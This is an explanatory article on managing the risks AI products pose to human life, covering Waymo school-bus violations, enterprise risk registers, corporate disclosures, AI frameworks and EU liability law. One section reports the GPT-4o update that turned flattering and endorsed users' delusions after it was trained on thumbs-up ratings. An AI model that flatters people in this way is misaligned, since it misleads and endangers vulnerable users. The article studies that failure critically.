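NHTSA learned from the news that a Waymo in Atlanta had stopped for a school bus on 22 September and then driven around the front of it, close to children who were getting off. The crash-reporting rules did not apply because the car hit nothing. NHTSA opened its first investigation of the problem that October with *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which cites one media report and no reports from the manufacturer. The agency reasoned that there had probably been other such incidents, because Waymo's cars were driving roughly two million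 miles a week.

In Austin, cameras on school buses recorded Waymo's cars, and by late November the school district had documented 19 violations. A district without cameras would have had much less to report. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, Topka (2025) asked Waymo, on behalf of NHTSA, whether it had fixed the software or would stop driving while children were travelling to and from school, as the district had requested. By January the district had counted 23 violations and said they had continued after the recall, according to Education Week (2026).

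One of the later incidents suggests why fixing one cause may not be enough. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo in Austin stopped for a school bus that was picking up children. The car's system prompted a remote worker in Michigan to confirm whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker answered "No", and the car drove past. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report, says five other vehicles also passed the bus. The Waymo had been the first to stop, so its software initially responded more safely than the people driving around it, but it then relied on the remote worker's wrong answer.

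NHTSA's new query covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that, according to the agency, most of the incidents it identified happened after 17 November 2025, by which time Waymo had finished the update. This is strong evidence that the update didn't eliminate the dangerous behaviour, but it doesn't show that the update had no effect, because the period after it was much longer.

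Suppose there were 100 incidents, 40 in the eight weeks before Waymo completed the update and 60 in the 50 weeks after. The rate would have fallen from five a week to just over one. But if all 60 happened by the end of March, the rate over those 19 weeks would have been about three a week, a much smaller improvement. Outsiders can't make this calculation because the real total is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports.

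Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March. That is encouraging, but schools close for the summer, and not every violation leads to a citation. Counting how many stopped school buses the cars met each month, and how many they passed, would be a better check. Waymo could probably produce those figures, since its cars have cameras and keep records. The query is not a finding that the fix failed.

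### The GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's correction was faster. It released an update to GPT-4o on 24 and 25 April 2025, when ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users. Users soon reported that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering and was supporting delusions and destructive ideas, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025). By Sunday 27 April the company had concluded that something was wrong, and it changed the model's instructions that night. On Monday it started restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

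OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) is unusually frank about the causes. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an extra training reward. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had limited the model's agreeableness. The fault resembled that of the medicines assistant in the example, which learned to give the short, confident answers that users rated highly.

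Several kinds of test had missed it:

- Automated tests of the model's abilities and behaviour generally looked good, and none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy.
- The safety tests that could block a release mostly concerned malicious users, although OpenAI also tested answers about suicide and health.
- In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new model.
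- Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but they did not specifically identify sycophancy.

OpenAI released the update anyway because users in the trial responded positively, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial could hardly have detected the danger. People often enjoy agreement, so someone whose delusion the chatbot endorses may well give it a thumbs-up. The people most at risk are also a tiny part of any sample. OpenAI later estimated that 0.07 percent of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, which would be 70 people in a trial of 100,000. Even if all 70 had received terrible responses, the average rating would barely have changed.

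OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said it would block releases over problems with deception, reliability or personality, even when the evidence was a tester's judgement and user ratings were good. It planned to let volunteers try some updates early, give more weight to hands-on testing, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it said it would put more weight on users' long-term satisfaction.

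These changes address the failures OpenAI identified. The power to block a release on a tester's judgement is probably the most important, because testers had noticed something that the measurements did not show. It will work only if OpenAI is willing to block a popular update when a few testers are worried about it.

OpenAI also caught this fault quickly because it affected ordinary conversations that anyone could post online. If an update had made answers worse only for people considering suicide, few of them would have posted their conversations, and the company might have taken months to notice.

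Restoring the old version removed whatever the update had added but kept any faults it already had. OpenAI's two accounts include no measurements of how agreeable either version was, so they don't show how much safer users became. The suit over Bowen Wan's death concerns replies that GPT-4o allegedly gave months later.

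## What does enterprise risk management miss?

A company may find a danger in its product and still not pay to fix it. Large companies have hundreds of problems that need money and the directors' attention, and many use enterprise risk management (ERM) to choose among them. ERM is the company-wide process for identifying, ranking and treating risks to the company's objectives. It covers fraud, strikes, hacking and exchange rates as well as accidents, so the company may have to weigh a chatbot that recommends dangerous doses against all of these.

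### From objectives to the boardroom

Two guides describe the process. The accounting firm PwC wrote *Enterprise Risk Management* (2017) for COSO, a committee sponsored by five American associations of accountants, auditors and finance executives. The other guide is ISO 31000, *Risk management* (2018), which ISO now lists as due for revision.

COSO sets out 20 principles, but the basic sequence is simple. Suppose the pharmacy chain that offers the medicines assistant sets an objective of raising its online sales by a fifth. The directors and managers decide how much risk they will accept to achieve it, which COSO calls the risk appetite. Managers then list what could affect the objective, usually in a risk register, and score each entry for how likely it is and how much it would matter. They assign each entry an owner and a treatment, such as adding a safeguard, buying insurance or accepting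 the risk. They also add up the risks across the company, compare the total with the risk appetite and report to the board.

ISO's process is similar. The organisation sets its criteria, then identifies, analyses, evaluates and treats its risks, and keeps reviewing the results.

Many companies divide risk management work using the three lines model, which the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA, 2020) published as an update of the older three lines of defense model. The first line is the people who deliver the product, such as the team that runs the assistant. The second is specialists, such as risk managers and compliance officers, who advise and challenge that team. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs.

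The IIA says the second line is never fully independent because it is part of management, while internal audit is accountable to the board. If the chain's risk manager objects to a launch, the chief executive can usually overrule them, but an internal auditor can take the same concern to the directors in a private meeting.

### What the process does well

ERM makes somebody responsible for problems that no single department owns. If the assistant's answers get worse after an update, the software supplier may blame the chain's settings, the IT department may blame the supplier, and the pharmacists may assume IT is dealing with it. Naming one owner in the risk register makes it harder for everyone to wait for someone else to act.

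Listing a danger in the risk register also affects how a company spends money. COSO suggests that a company could treat every risk as "a request for resources", and the owner of a listed danger can at least compete for a budget. The owner also has a regular occasion to explain that a safeguard isn't working and ask for a better one. Without a register entry, a worried engineer may have no one to turn to except a manager whose bonus depends on the launch.

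Enterprise risk management can also help bad news reach people who can act on it. COSO says the board's role may include challenging management's strategy and approving managers' pay. Directors who learn that the assistant is hurting customers could delay its expansion or stop rewarding managers for how many people use it.

ERM can also reveal dangers that a study of one product would miss. Suppose the chain uses the same language model to answer dosing questions, check for drug interactions and draft labels. The three teams responsible might each consider a faulty update tolerable because they expect another part of the service to catch the errors. Someone reviewing the whole company would see that all three uses could fail on the same day.

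Enterprise risk management does not show how a product could injure someone. Khlaaf warns that people often confuse risk management, the continuous process of dealing with all of an organisation's risks, with risk assessment, the part of that process that examines the risks of a particular system. A risk register can list an AI assistant with an owner and a score even though nobody has done a hazard analysis.

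### A fatal dose in the register

ISO 31000 defines risk in terms of the organisation's objectives, and a consequence as an outcome that affects them, while safety engineers count harm to anyone. The two approaches lead to different risk assessments when a product kills someone and the company pays little or nothing.

Suppose the pharmacy chain's assistant is expected to cause one fatal overdose a year. Families link only one death in six to the assistant, and each linked death costs the chain $12 million, so the average cost is $2 million per death. The chain rates each risk's likelihood and cost from 1 to 5 and multiplies the two ratings. An event that happens every year gets 5 for likelihood. A cost of $1 million to $10 million gets 2, $10 million to $50 million gets 3, and $50 million to $200 million gets 4.

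| Register entry (invented figures) | Likelihood | Cost to the chain per event | Score | Average cost a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment system fails for a day | 4 (every two years) | 4 ($60 million) | 16 | $30 million |
| Thieves copy customer records | 3 (every five years) | 4 ($100 million) | 12 | $20 million |
| Warehouse staff strike | 4 (every three years) | 3 ($30 million) | 12 | $10 million |
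| Assistant gives a fatal dose | 5 (every year) | 2 ($2 million) | 10 | $2 million |

If the board sees only entries that score 12 or more, it will discuss the payment system and never hear about the deaths. Ranking the risks by average cost wouldn't help, because the fatal dose would also come last.

Even if the chain valued a life at a little over $10 million, as American government agencies typically do, the payment failure would cost more per year than the deaths, so the low rank alone doesn't prove that the chain has its priorities wrong. The chain goes wrong when it decides what to spend. Suppose that for $3 million a year, pharmacists could review the riskiest questions and prevent nearly all of the deaths. The chain would save only $2 million, so the review would look like a waste of money. If the chain counted the customers' lives, the review would be worth more than three times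 what it costs.

The calculation also produces a lower risk score when deaths go undiscovered. If the chain followed up with its customers and told every bereaved family what had happened, each death would cost it $12 million instead of $2 million. The score would rise from 10 to 15, the entry would reach the board, and the safeguard would pay for itself, although the assistant would be no more dangerous than before.

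ISO's definition lets a company count more than money. InterPARES Trust, a research project on records, quotes ISO's 2009 risk vocabulary, which gave "financial, health and safety, and environmental goals" as examples of objectives. The 2018 standard says that objectives can have different aspects, and its definition of a stakeholder includes anyone a decision can affect. If the chain made customers' safety an objective and gave any death the maximum impact score of 5, the fatal dose would score 25 and rank at the top.

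Enterprise risk management can include deaths among customers and strangers, but only if the company decides to count them. A safety objective that covers only employees would not help a father who looks up a dose for his child. An objective that covers customers would not help him either if the company never learns when customers die.

The score can also be out of date. Registers often show the residual risk, which is the risk left after safeguards, and ISO cautions that a safeguard may not have the effect people assume. If fewer customers check the packet than when the chain scored the assistant, the risk is higher, but the score stays the same until someone measures again how many customers check.

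### What companies tell investors

Companies rarely publish their risk registers, so outsiders have to infer their contents from other evidence, such as legally required disclosures. In the United States, companies registered with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) must disclose their material risks, meaning those a reasonable investor would probably consider important.

Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Risks Count?*, compared these disclosures with AI incidents. They collected 9,001 incidents since 2016 from three public databases, and 18,229 filings from 328 companies that had provided or deployed the systems involved. They used language models to sort the incidents and filings into 24 types of risk, and people checked samples of the results. For 1,901 incidents, they had filings from both before and after the incident.

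| Did the company disclose this type of risk? | Incidents | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither | 950 | 50.0% |

In half of the incidents, therefore, the company had not disclosed that type of risk before the incident or in its next regular filing. In one, in December 2018, a robot in an Amazon warehouse in New Jersey punctured a can of bear repellent. Twenty-four workers went to hospital, one in critical condition. Amazon's annual reports before and after the incident didn't mention any harm from AI.

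Companies disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and attacks, but for only 2 percent of what the researchers call social system harms. These include disinformation, damage to the news media and concentration of power. Few individuals can sue over such harms because they affect society broadly. This supports the idea that companies notice a harm when it could hurt their business, although the researchers couldn't observe those business effects directly.

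The gap between 67 and 2 percent is less important for injuries in ordinary use, because few social system harms are injuries. Overreliance and unsafe use is a more relevant category, and more than half of its incidents involved an undisclosed type of risk. Tesla disclosed the dangers of its driver-assistance systems, but Alphabet, Meta and Snap disclosed little about the equivalent risks of their chatbots.

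Even when companies did disclose a risk, they often described it as a danger to themselves. The researchers looked at 383 disclosed incidents that involved failures or limitations of AI systems. For 245 of them (64 percent), the company named only itself as the victim, for example of fines or damage to its reputation. The pharmacy chain would be doing the same if it warned investors about lawsuits over wrong doses without mentioning that anyone might be poisoned.

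Deployers disclosed risks less often than providers. Companies had disclosed the type of risk in advance for 58 percent of incidents when they provided the system, 38 percent when they both provided and deployed it, and 24 percent when they only deployed it. A deployer may assume that the supplier is responsible for the danger, or that a general warning about defective products covers it.

Disclosure has improved. The share of incidents involving an undisclosed type of risk fell from 68 percent in 2022 to 26 percent in the first half of 2026. But companies don't seem to have learned mainly from their own incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues counted 972 cases in which a company began to disclose a type of AI risk, and only 6 percent came within a year after the company had an incident of that type. Most of the 972 came after ChatGPT's release, and more than a quarter came in the first three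 months of 2024, when companies were filing their annual reports. Some of the improvement may therefore come from lawyers adding the same warnings that other companies use.

The study matched types of risk, not particular hazards, which makes companies look better prepared than they may be. A company that warned of inaccurate AI output in a filing would count as having disclosed the relevant risk whether its chatbot gave a wrong cinema time or advised a fatal dose. One of the models checked 94 incidents for which companies had disclosed the type of risk both before and after the incident. For 46, it found a passage about the same kind of system or use. For another 43, the matching passage was either a general statement, such as Microsoft's warning that "AI algorithms may be flawed", or about a different system. The other five didn't match.

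Filings are also only indirect evidence of how a company manages risk. Amazon could have had strict safety rules for its warehouse robots and still decided that one accident wouldn't matter to investors in such a large company. Another company could warn investors about every risk without reducing any of them. Failing to disclose a type of risk isn't necessarily illegal. The study also excludes companies that don't file with the SEC, such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any company in the study except Alphabet.

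Still, giving investors information about safety may change what companies do. Allmendinger and colleagues cite a 2017 study by Hans Christensen and others, who found that injuries at American mines fell after the owners had to include their safety records in financial reports.

### What surveys measure

Surveys could in principle show what happens inside companies, but the best-known ones reveal little about injuries. The Conference Board, a research group funded by its member companies, and the data firm ESGAUGE counted how many S&P 500 companies named AI as a material risk. The share rose from 12 percent in 2023 to 72 percent in 2025. This too is a count of filings, and it doesn't distinguish a company that worries only about its reputation from one that has tested its product for dangerous errors.

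The consulting firm EY surveyed 975 senior executives in 2025, and 99 percent said their companies had lost money because of AI-related risks. Such a high figure suggests a very broad definition of loss. The executives most often named failures to comply with AI regulations, setbacks to sustainability goals and biased outputs. In a 2025 survey by McKinsey, another consulting firm, about half of respondents whose organisations used AI said it had caused at least one negative consequence, and nearly a third of respondents reported problems from inaccuracy.

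Both firms ran their own surveys and sell advice on AI, so they benefit if companies feel unprepared. The answers may still be accurate, but neither set of figures shows how many companies count the people their systems injure. Managers can't report harm that their companies never recorded. Researchers would learn more by asking to see each company's risk register and checking whether it lists injury to customers, when someone last tested the safeguard, and whether the board has ever discussed the risk.

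### Texas City and the wrong safety number

Official investigations can reveal things about a company that surveys can't. On 23 March 2005, an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 workers and injured 180 other people. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB) examined BP's management as well as the equipment, and published its final report in 2007.

Operators were restarting a unit that makes ingredients for petrol. They pumped flammable liquid into a 170-foot tower for more than three hours without letting any out, while a faulty gauge showed the level falling. The liquid overflowed into an old venting system and shot out of a stack. It formed a cloud of vapour that exploded, probably ignited by an idling truck. The victims were contractors working in and around temporary trailers, which BP had placed as close as 121 feet from the base of the venting system.

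BP relied on the refinery's personal injury rate, which is a poor measure of process safety, the prevention of fires, explosions and chemical releases. The rate was very low, but it mostly reflects accidents such as slips, falls and vehicle collisions, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *CSB's final report cites 'broken safety culture' at BP*. BP's version also counted a death the same as an injury.

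Suppose a refinery has a one in 50 chance each year of an explosion that kills 15 people. That averages 0.3 deaths a year, but the refinery has about an 82 percent chance of going ten years without an explosion. In that time, its managers could reduce the injury rate by handing out better boots and believe the site was getting safer.

Better indicators existed. In the years before the disaster, the venting stack had released flammable material in eight serious incidents, and most startups of the unit had produced high liquid levels in the tower. Neither BP nor the refinery's previous owner, Amoco, investigated these events. In 2002, BP's engineers proposed connecting the stack to a flare, which would have burned off escaping vapour safely, but the company chose a cheaper option.

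Besides poor measurement, CSB blamed cost-cutting and pressure to produce. It found that numerous audits had identified serious safety problems, but managers had done too little, too late. No member of BP's board was responsible for checking its programmes to prevent major accidents. CSB's chairman, Carolyn Merritt, said that executives and the board "either did not get, or failed to respond to" audits and risk information (Claims Journal, 2007). A company can get this information to its directors by improving its reports, but the directors must also be willing to spend money or reduce output when the reports show serious problems.

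The lesson about indicators applies to AI too. OpenAI trusted users' good ratings when it released the flattering version of GPT-4o, although some testers felt something was wrong. Waymo's low injury rate on city streets didn't measure the risk that its cars would drive into closed freeway lanes. Both numbers were accurate, but they measured something other than the danger. AI companies can look for warning signs equivalent to BP's high liquid levels, such as dangerous answers that no user happened to follow.

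The comparison is limited because Texas City was a single disaster with physical causes that engineers already understood, whereas an AI product may injure people one at a time through errors nobody has identified. That can make the problem worse, since scattered deaths are much easier to miss than an explosion.

### What Boeing's directors were supposed to know

In *U.S. Chemical Safety Board Concludes Organizational and Safety Deficiencies at All Levels*, the board's chairman said that companies should give process safety the same attention and scrutiny as their finances. A court later considered a claim that Boeing's directors had failed to oversee safety. Stockholders brought the claim on the company's behalf after two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

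Delaware law makes such suits very hard to win. Stockholders must show that the directors acted in bad faith, either by making no real attempt to set up a system for reporting important risks or by knowingly ignoring warnings from such a system. In September 2021, a Delaware Court of Chancery judge allowed most of the case against Boeing's directors to go ahead in *In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation*. The stockholders had adequately alleged a "complete failure to establish a reporting system for airplane safety", according to Hogan Lovells' *Delaware Chancery Court finds Boeing Board oversight allegations satisfy Caremark standards*. They had also adequately alleged that the directors ignored a warning sign of safety problems.

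The audit committee of Boeing's board oversaw risk in general, as the legal site JD Supra notes in its account of the ruling, but no committee was specifically responsible for safety. A board can therefore review a company's risks without any director regularly asking whether the product could kill people.

The ruling did not establish that the directors had done anything wrong. A&O Shearman's *Delaware Court Of Chancery Upholds Alleged Safety-Related Caremark Claims* (2021) explains that it was a decision on a motion to dismiss, so the court assessed the stockholders' allegations without deciding whether they could prove them. Boeing's directors stressed in their *Motion for Clarification Pursuant to Court of Chancery Rule 59(f)* that the court had only a partial record, and said they were confident about the full one. The parties settled for $237.5 million, JD Supra reported, so there was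 no trial. The claim was for Boeing's losses rather than those of the victims' families, so even this case about safety treated the crashes as damage to the company.

After a panel called a door plug blew out of a 737 MAX in flight in January 2024, stockholders again sued the board for poor oversight. The same judge dismissed the claims on 13 August 2026, in the Delaware Court of Chancery's *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation* (2026). This time the company's records showed dedicated monitoring by the board, which had also agreed to slow production for the sake of quality and safety, according to Skadden's *Delaware Court of Chancery Dismisses Caremark Board Oversight Claim Against Boeing* (2026).

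The two cases suggest that a proper reporting system can protect directors from liability even when it doesn't prevent an accident. This is reasonable, since no board can stop every failure on a factory floor. But it means a company can satisfy this legal duty without showing that its products are acceptably safe.

For AI, the precedent is most relevant to companies whose whole business depends on a dangerous product working safely. The 2021 decision treated airplane safety as "mission-critical" for Boeing, and a court could easily treat crash safety the same way at a robotaxi company. It is less clear how a court would treat a pharmacy chain with one chatbot among hundreds of computer systems. Its directors could argue that the chatbot was a minor part of the business, which is how it would appear in the register above, at $2 million a year.

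## How should companies manage risks to life from AI?

The pharmacy chain followed a recognised process, but its board was never told about the deaths its assistant caused. To prevent this, a company has to decide in advance how much harm to people it will accept, and keep to that limit even when a safeguard costs more money than it saves. Several frameworks describe how companies should manage AI risk, but only some require them to set such a limit.

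### What the main frameworks require

NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework divides risk management into four functions. Under "govern", a company assigns responsibilities and writes policies. Under "map", it describes the system, its setting and the people it could affect. Under "measure", it tests the system, and under "manage", it decides what to do about the results, including whether to go ahead with the system. Companies should show that the remaining safety risk is within their tolerance, but they choose that tolerance themselves.

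ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, which is the policies, roles, records and audits a company uses to control its AI. Companies that follow it must assess how their AI could affect individuals and society as well as themselves. They must also define which risks they accept, but the standard doesn't set an acceptable level of risk. An outside auditor can certify a company's management system, but that doesn't certify that its products are safe.

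A companion standard, ISO/IEC 23894, gives guidance on applying ISO 31000 to AI. It suggests safety as a possible objective but keeps ISO 31000's definition of risk as an effect on objectives. A company can therefore follow the standard and still rank a customer's death by its financial cost to the company.

Article 9 of the EU AI Act is stricter and will bind providers of high-risk systems. They must look for known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. They must reduce these risks through design as far as technically feasible, and test the system against thresholds they set beforehand. The provider must then judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable, for each hazard and for the system as a whole. The Act sets no numerical limit on acceptable risk, but a regulator can dispute the provider's judgement.

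Aviation companies use safety management systems, which have four parts: a safety policy, risk management, checks that the safeguards work, and training and communication. U.S. airlines have been required to use them since 2018, and in 2024 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) extended the rule to charter operators and some manufacturers. Each company must name an executive who is accountable for safety and give employees a confidential way to report hazards. The most useful part for AI companies to add is probably the continuing check on safeguards, because reviewers can start to miss more problems, or users can become less careful, even when the software hasn't changed.

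| Framework | Is it binding? | Must someone judge harm to people? | Who sets the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | No | Yes, against the company's own tolerance | The company |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | No, though customers may ask for a certificate | Partly: the company must assess effects on people but decides how much they count | The company |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | No | No, it only gives guidance on the process | The company |
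| AI Act, Article 9 | Yes, for high-risk systems from December 2027 or August 2028 | Yes, for each hazard and overall | The provider, and a regulator can object |
| Aviation safety management | Yes, for airlines and many other aviation companies | Yes, for each hazard | The company, within the regulator's rules |

No published study appears to have compared injuries at companies that have and haven't adopted the AI frameworks. The best evidence comes from older industries. In a 2012 review for Australia's transport safety investigator, Matthew Thomas concluded that safety management systems appeared to reduce accidents in high-risk industries, but there were few good studies, and he couldn't tell which parts of the systems mattered most. In 2024 Kala Viswanathan and colleagues reported that injuries fell at American workplaces after they were certified to the safety standard OHSAS 18001.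 Safer workplaces were also more likely to seek certification, so simply comparing certified and uncertified companies would exaggerate the benefit. These studies make it reasonable to expect some benefit from a similar system for AI, but they don't show how large it would be.

### A limit that revenue cannot offset

The pharmacy chain can start by scoring harm to people separately from financial harm and never combining the two scores. Any hazard that could kill a customer then goes to the board, even if it would cost the company nothing.

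Next, the chain needs a limit. A limit on the rate of dangerous answers, such as one in 100,000, would let the service grow. In the earlier example, the medicines assistant answers 40 million dosing questions a year, gives 400 dangerous answers and causes two serious injuries. The same users would have suffered six injuries with leaflets and search engines. A cap of two injuries a year would stop the chain from ever expanding the service, even though at three times the size the assistant would injure six people where the alternatives would have injured 18.

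Injuries that the product prevents can therefore count in its favour, because they are also harm to people, but revenue can't. If the rate rises to two in 100,000, the chain has to fix or restrict the assistant, however well it is selling. Even when the rate is under the limit, the chain should make any improvement whose cost is not grossly disproportionate to the harm it prevents.

The limit should also apply to each vulnerable group separately. Suppose 2 percent of the questions concern children, and the assistant gives a dangerous answer to one in 5,000 of these. That produces 160 of the 400 dangerous answers. The overall rate is at the limit, but a question about a child is about 33 times as likely to get a dangerous answer as any other question.

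Behrens and Özcan, in *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, compare AI with sectors such as nuclear power, where government agencies define acceptable risk and operators have to prove that they meet it. American operators have to show that the chance of damage to a reactor's core is below one in 10,000 a year. If all of the country's roughly 94 reactors were exactly at that limit, they would average one such accident about every century. AI developers, by contrast, mostly govern themselves. Regulators could set similar limits for narrow products such as dosing assistants, where errors can be counted, but for a general chatbot they would first have to agree on what to count.

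### Who can stop a release

A limit does little good if the people who want to launch the product also decide whether it meets the limit. American airlines face a similar conflict. Before every scheduled flight, the captain and a dispatcher on the ground must both sign the release, and they may do so only if both believe the flight can be made safely.

The chain could give the same power to a senior pharmacist outside the product team, whose pay doesn't depend on sales and who reports directly to the board. The pharmacist should be able to switch off a live product as well as delay a new one. If the chief executive can overrule the pharmacist, the directors should receive the reasons in writing before the launch. Otherwise, the company may find out only after an accident how often it overrules its safety staff.

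The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models requires providers to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Providers must also give the people responsible enough money, staff, information and computing power, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). The code concerns large-scale dangers, but people who manage risks in ordinary use need resources too. A pharmacist with no budget for testing, for example, would have little to base a decision on.

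### What the board should see

Companies should link every serious hazard in the product team's hazard log to an entry in the company's risk register, so that a new measurement updates both. Each estimate should also have an expiry date. For example, if a safeguard depends on users checking the packet, and nobody has measured in the past year how many do, the register should show the safeguard as unproven rather than repeat the old score.

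The directors can then see warning signs together with injuries. A quarterly report might look like this:

| Measure (invented figures) | Limit | This quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injuries linked to the assistant | Investigate every one | 0 |
| Dangerous answers per 100,000, all users | 1 | 1 |
| Dangerous answers per 100,000, questions about children | 1 | 20 |
| Users who check the packet | At least 90% | 74% |
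| Model changes tested before customers used them | All | 2 of 3 |

When the share of users who don't check rises from 10 to 26 percent, the expected number of serious injuries rises from two a year to about five. A board that saw only the first row would miss this and think the quarter had gone well. Even at the higher rate, the chain would have about a one in four chance of a quarter with no injuries, and it may never hear about some that do happen. The chain needs to act on the third row at once. It can stop answering questions about children while it looks for the cause, and keep the service running for adults.

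### Buying a model without seeing inside it

The chain sends questions to a supplier's model and gets answers back, so it can't inspect the training data or find out why an answer was wrong.

Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues (2026), in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, examined this problem with staff from a bank. Under the AI Act, a company that builds a high-risk system on someone else's model is responsible for the finished system, but the supplier may hold the information the company needs to show that the system complies. The study concerns software that ranks job applicants, where the danger is discrimination rather than injury, but the pharmacy chain would have the same difficulty getting the evidence it needs.

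The chain can address part of the problem in its contract, which should require the supplier to announce model changes in advance, keep the old version available during testing, disclose known failures, and report dangerous answers that other customers find. A large supplier may refuse to negotiate with a small buyer. EU law will help when the finished system is high-risk. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, the supplier and the provider must agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider needs. Authorities will be able to fine companies that don't comply.

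The chain can do the rest without the supplier. If it tested 3,000 answers and found no dangerous doses, it could conclude only that the rate is probably below one in 1,000, by the rule of three. To support a limit of one in 100,000, it would need about 300,000 answers without a dangerous dose. Pharmacists can't read that many, but a program can compare each dose with a table of maximum doses and send doubtful answers to a pharmacist. The chain also has to check a sample of the answers that pass, in case the program misses some kinds of error.

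The same table can protect customers. If the model gives a dangerous dose once in 10,000 answers and checking answers against the table blocks 90 percent of these, the rate falls to one in 100,000. This works even if the supplier reveals nothing. But the check can't detect a correct adult dose given for a child, so the assistant has to ask the patient's age before it gives a dose.

Finally, the chain can repeat a fixed set of questions every night to detect changes that the supplier hasn't announced. If it can't get enough evidence for a use, it should narrow that use. An assistant that covers 50 common medicines for adults is much easier to check than one that will discuss any drug with anyone.

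### High-risk duties in Europe

A company may be unwilling to spend money on strangers' safety unless injuring them would cost it money. The law can impose that cost through regulation, with fines for companies that neglect their duties, or through liability, which makes companies compensate the people they hurt.

The Digital Omnibus delayed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for a list of sensitive uses, and to August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. The list includes triaging emergency patients, so software like the nurse-line assistant could qualify as high-risk. A medicines assistant could too if its provider presents it as a medical device, though a general chatbot may not.

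Driverless cars come mainly under their own safety laws, and since the Omnibus, so does machinery such as factory robots. The European Commission must add the AI Act's main requirements to the machinery safety laws by August 2028.

If a company puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties start, the duties will apply only once the company significantly changes the system's design. Systems used by public authorities must comply by August 2030 even without such a change. A company could therefore avoid the duties for years by launching in November 2027, although a product that depends on frequent model updates may not stay exempt for long.

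The delay arose because the European standards bodies missed their deadlines. Companies that follow the bodies' official standards can presume that they comply with the Act. By October 2026 the bodies had published only one standard, on quality management, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its researchers keep up to date.

### Liability for defective software

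The EU has also rewritten its 1985 product liability rules. Directive 2024/2853 makes manufacturers liable for death and injury from defective products even if they weren't careless, and explicitly treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law, and it covers products that companies place on the market after that date. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that a business selling an AI agent under its own brand is liable for harm to people but not for money the agent loses. If the pharmacy chain puts its name on the assistant, it can't avoid liability because someone else built the model.

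The directive also makes defects easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove that the product was defective or caused the injury, the court can presume this once the injured person shows that it is likely.

In the register example, families linked only one death in six to the assistant, so the deaths cost the chain an average of $2 million a year, less than the $3 million safeguard. If better access to evidence let families link one death in four, the average cost would rise to $3 million and the safeguard would pay for itself, so the chain might buy it.

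It is less certain that the directive covers bad advice. In 2021 the EU's highest court considered an Austrian newspaper column that told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. A reader who followed the advice had a toxic reaction, but the court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service and not part of the physical object. That case concerned print and was decided under the old rules. The new directive covers software, but its preamble says that information is not a product. A chatbot company could argue that a wrong dose is information, and the injured customer could reply that software built to recommend doses is defective if the doses are dangerous. The customer seems to have the better argument if the chatbot is a dedicated medicines assistant, but courts will have to decide.

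The Commission withdrew a separate proposal, the AI Liability Directive, that would have made it easier to sue over AI under national fault rules. *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026) discusses the gaps this left and the difficulty of assigning responsibility among several companies. In October, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that members of the European Parliament disagree about whether to bring such rules back.

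American courts face the same question about information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people who had relied on a mushroom encyclopedia needed liver transplants, and a federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book are not a product. In 2025, the Florida judge in the *Garcia* chatbot case similarly ruled that Character.AI could count as a product for claims about the app's design, but not for claims about the ideas or expressions within it. *Garcia* settled before an appeal, and the families' cases in San Francisco have not reached a verdict, so the question remains open. Claims Journal's *As AI Laws Proliferate, Liability and Coverage Questions Multiply* (2026) described the questions as still growing in late October.

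Companies face less doubt about product liability when software controls a car, because a car is clearly a product. In August 2025 a Miami jury found Tesla one third responsible for a 2019 crash in which a driver using Autopilot killed a 22-year-old woman. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal. The driver had been reaching for his phone, so the verdict shows that a user's distraction doesn't necessarily relieve the manufacturer of liability.

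Hiding a record of an accident can also be expensive. In October 2023 a Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet after another car had thrown her into its path. Cruise's first reports to regulators left out the dragging. The company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million civil penalty and a $500,000 criminal fine, according to Claims Journal's *When AI Leaves the Screen, the Stakes Change* (2026). Logs can disappear within hours, so a company should decide before an accident who will preserve them.

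### What insurers will not cover

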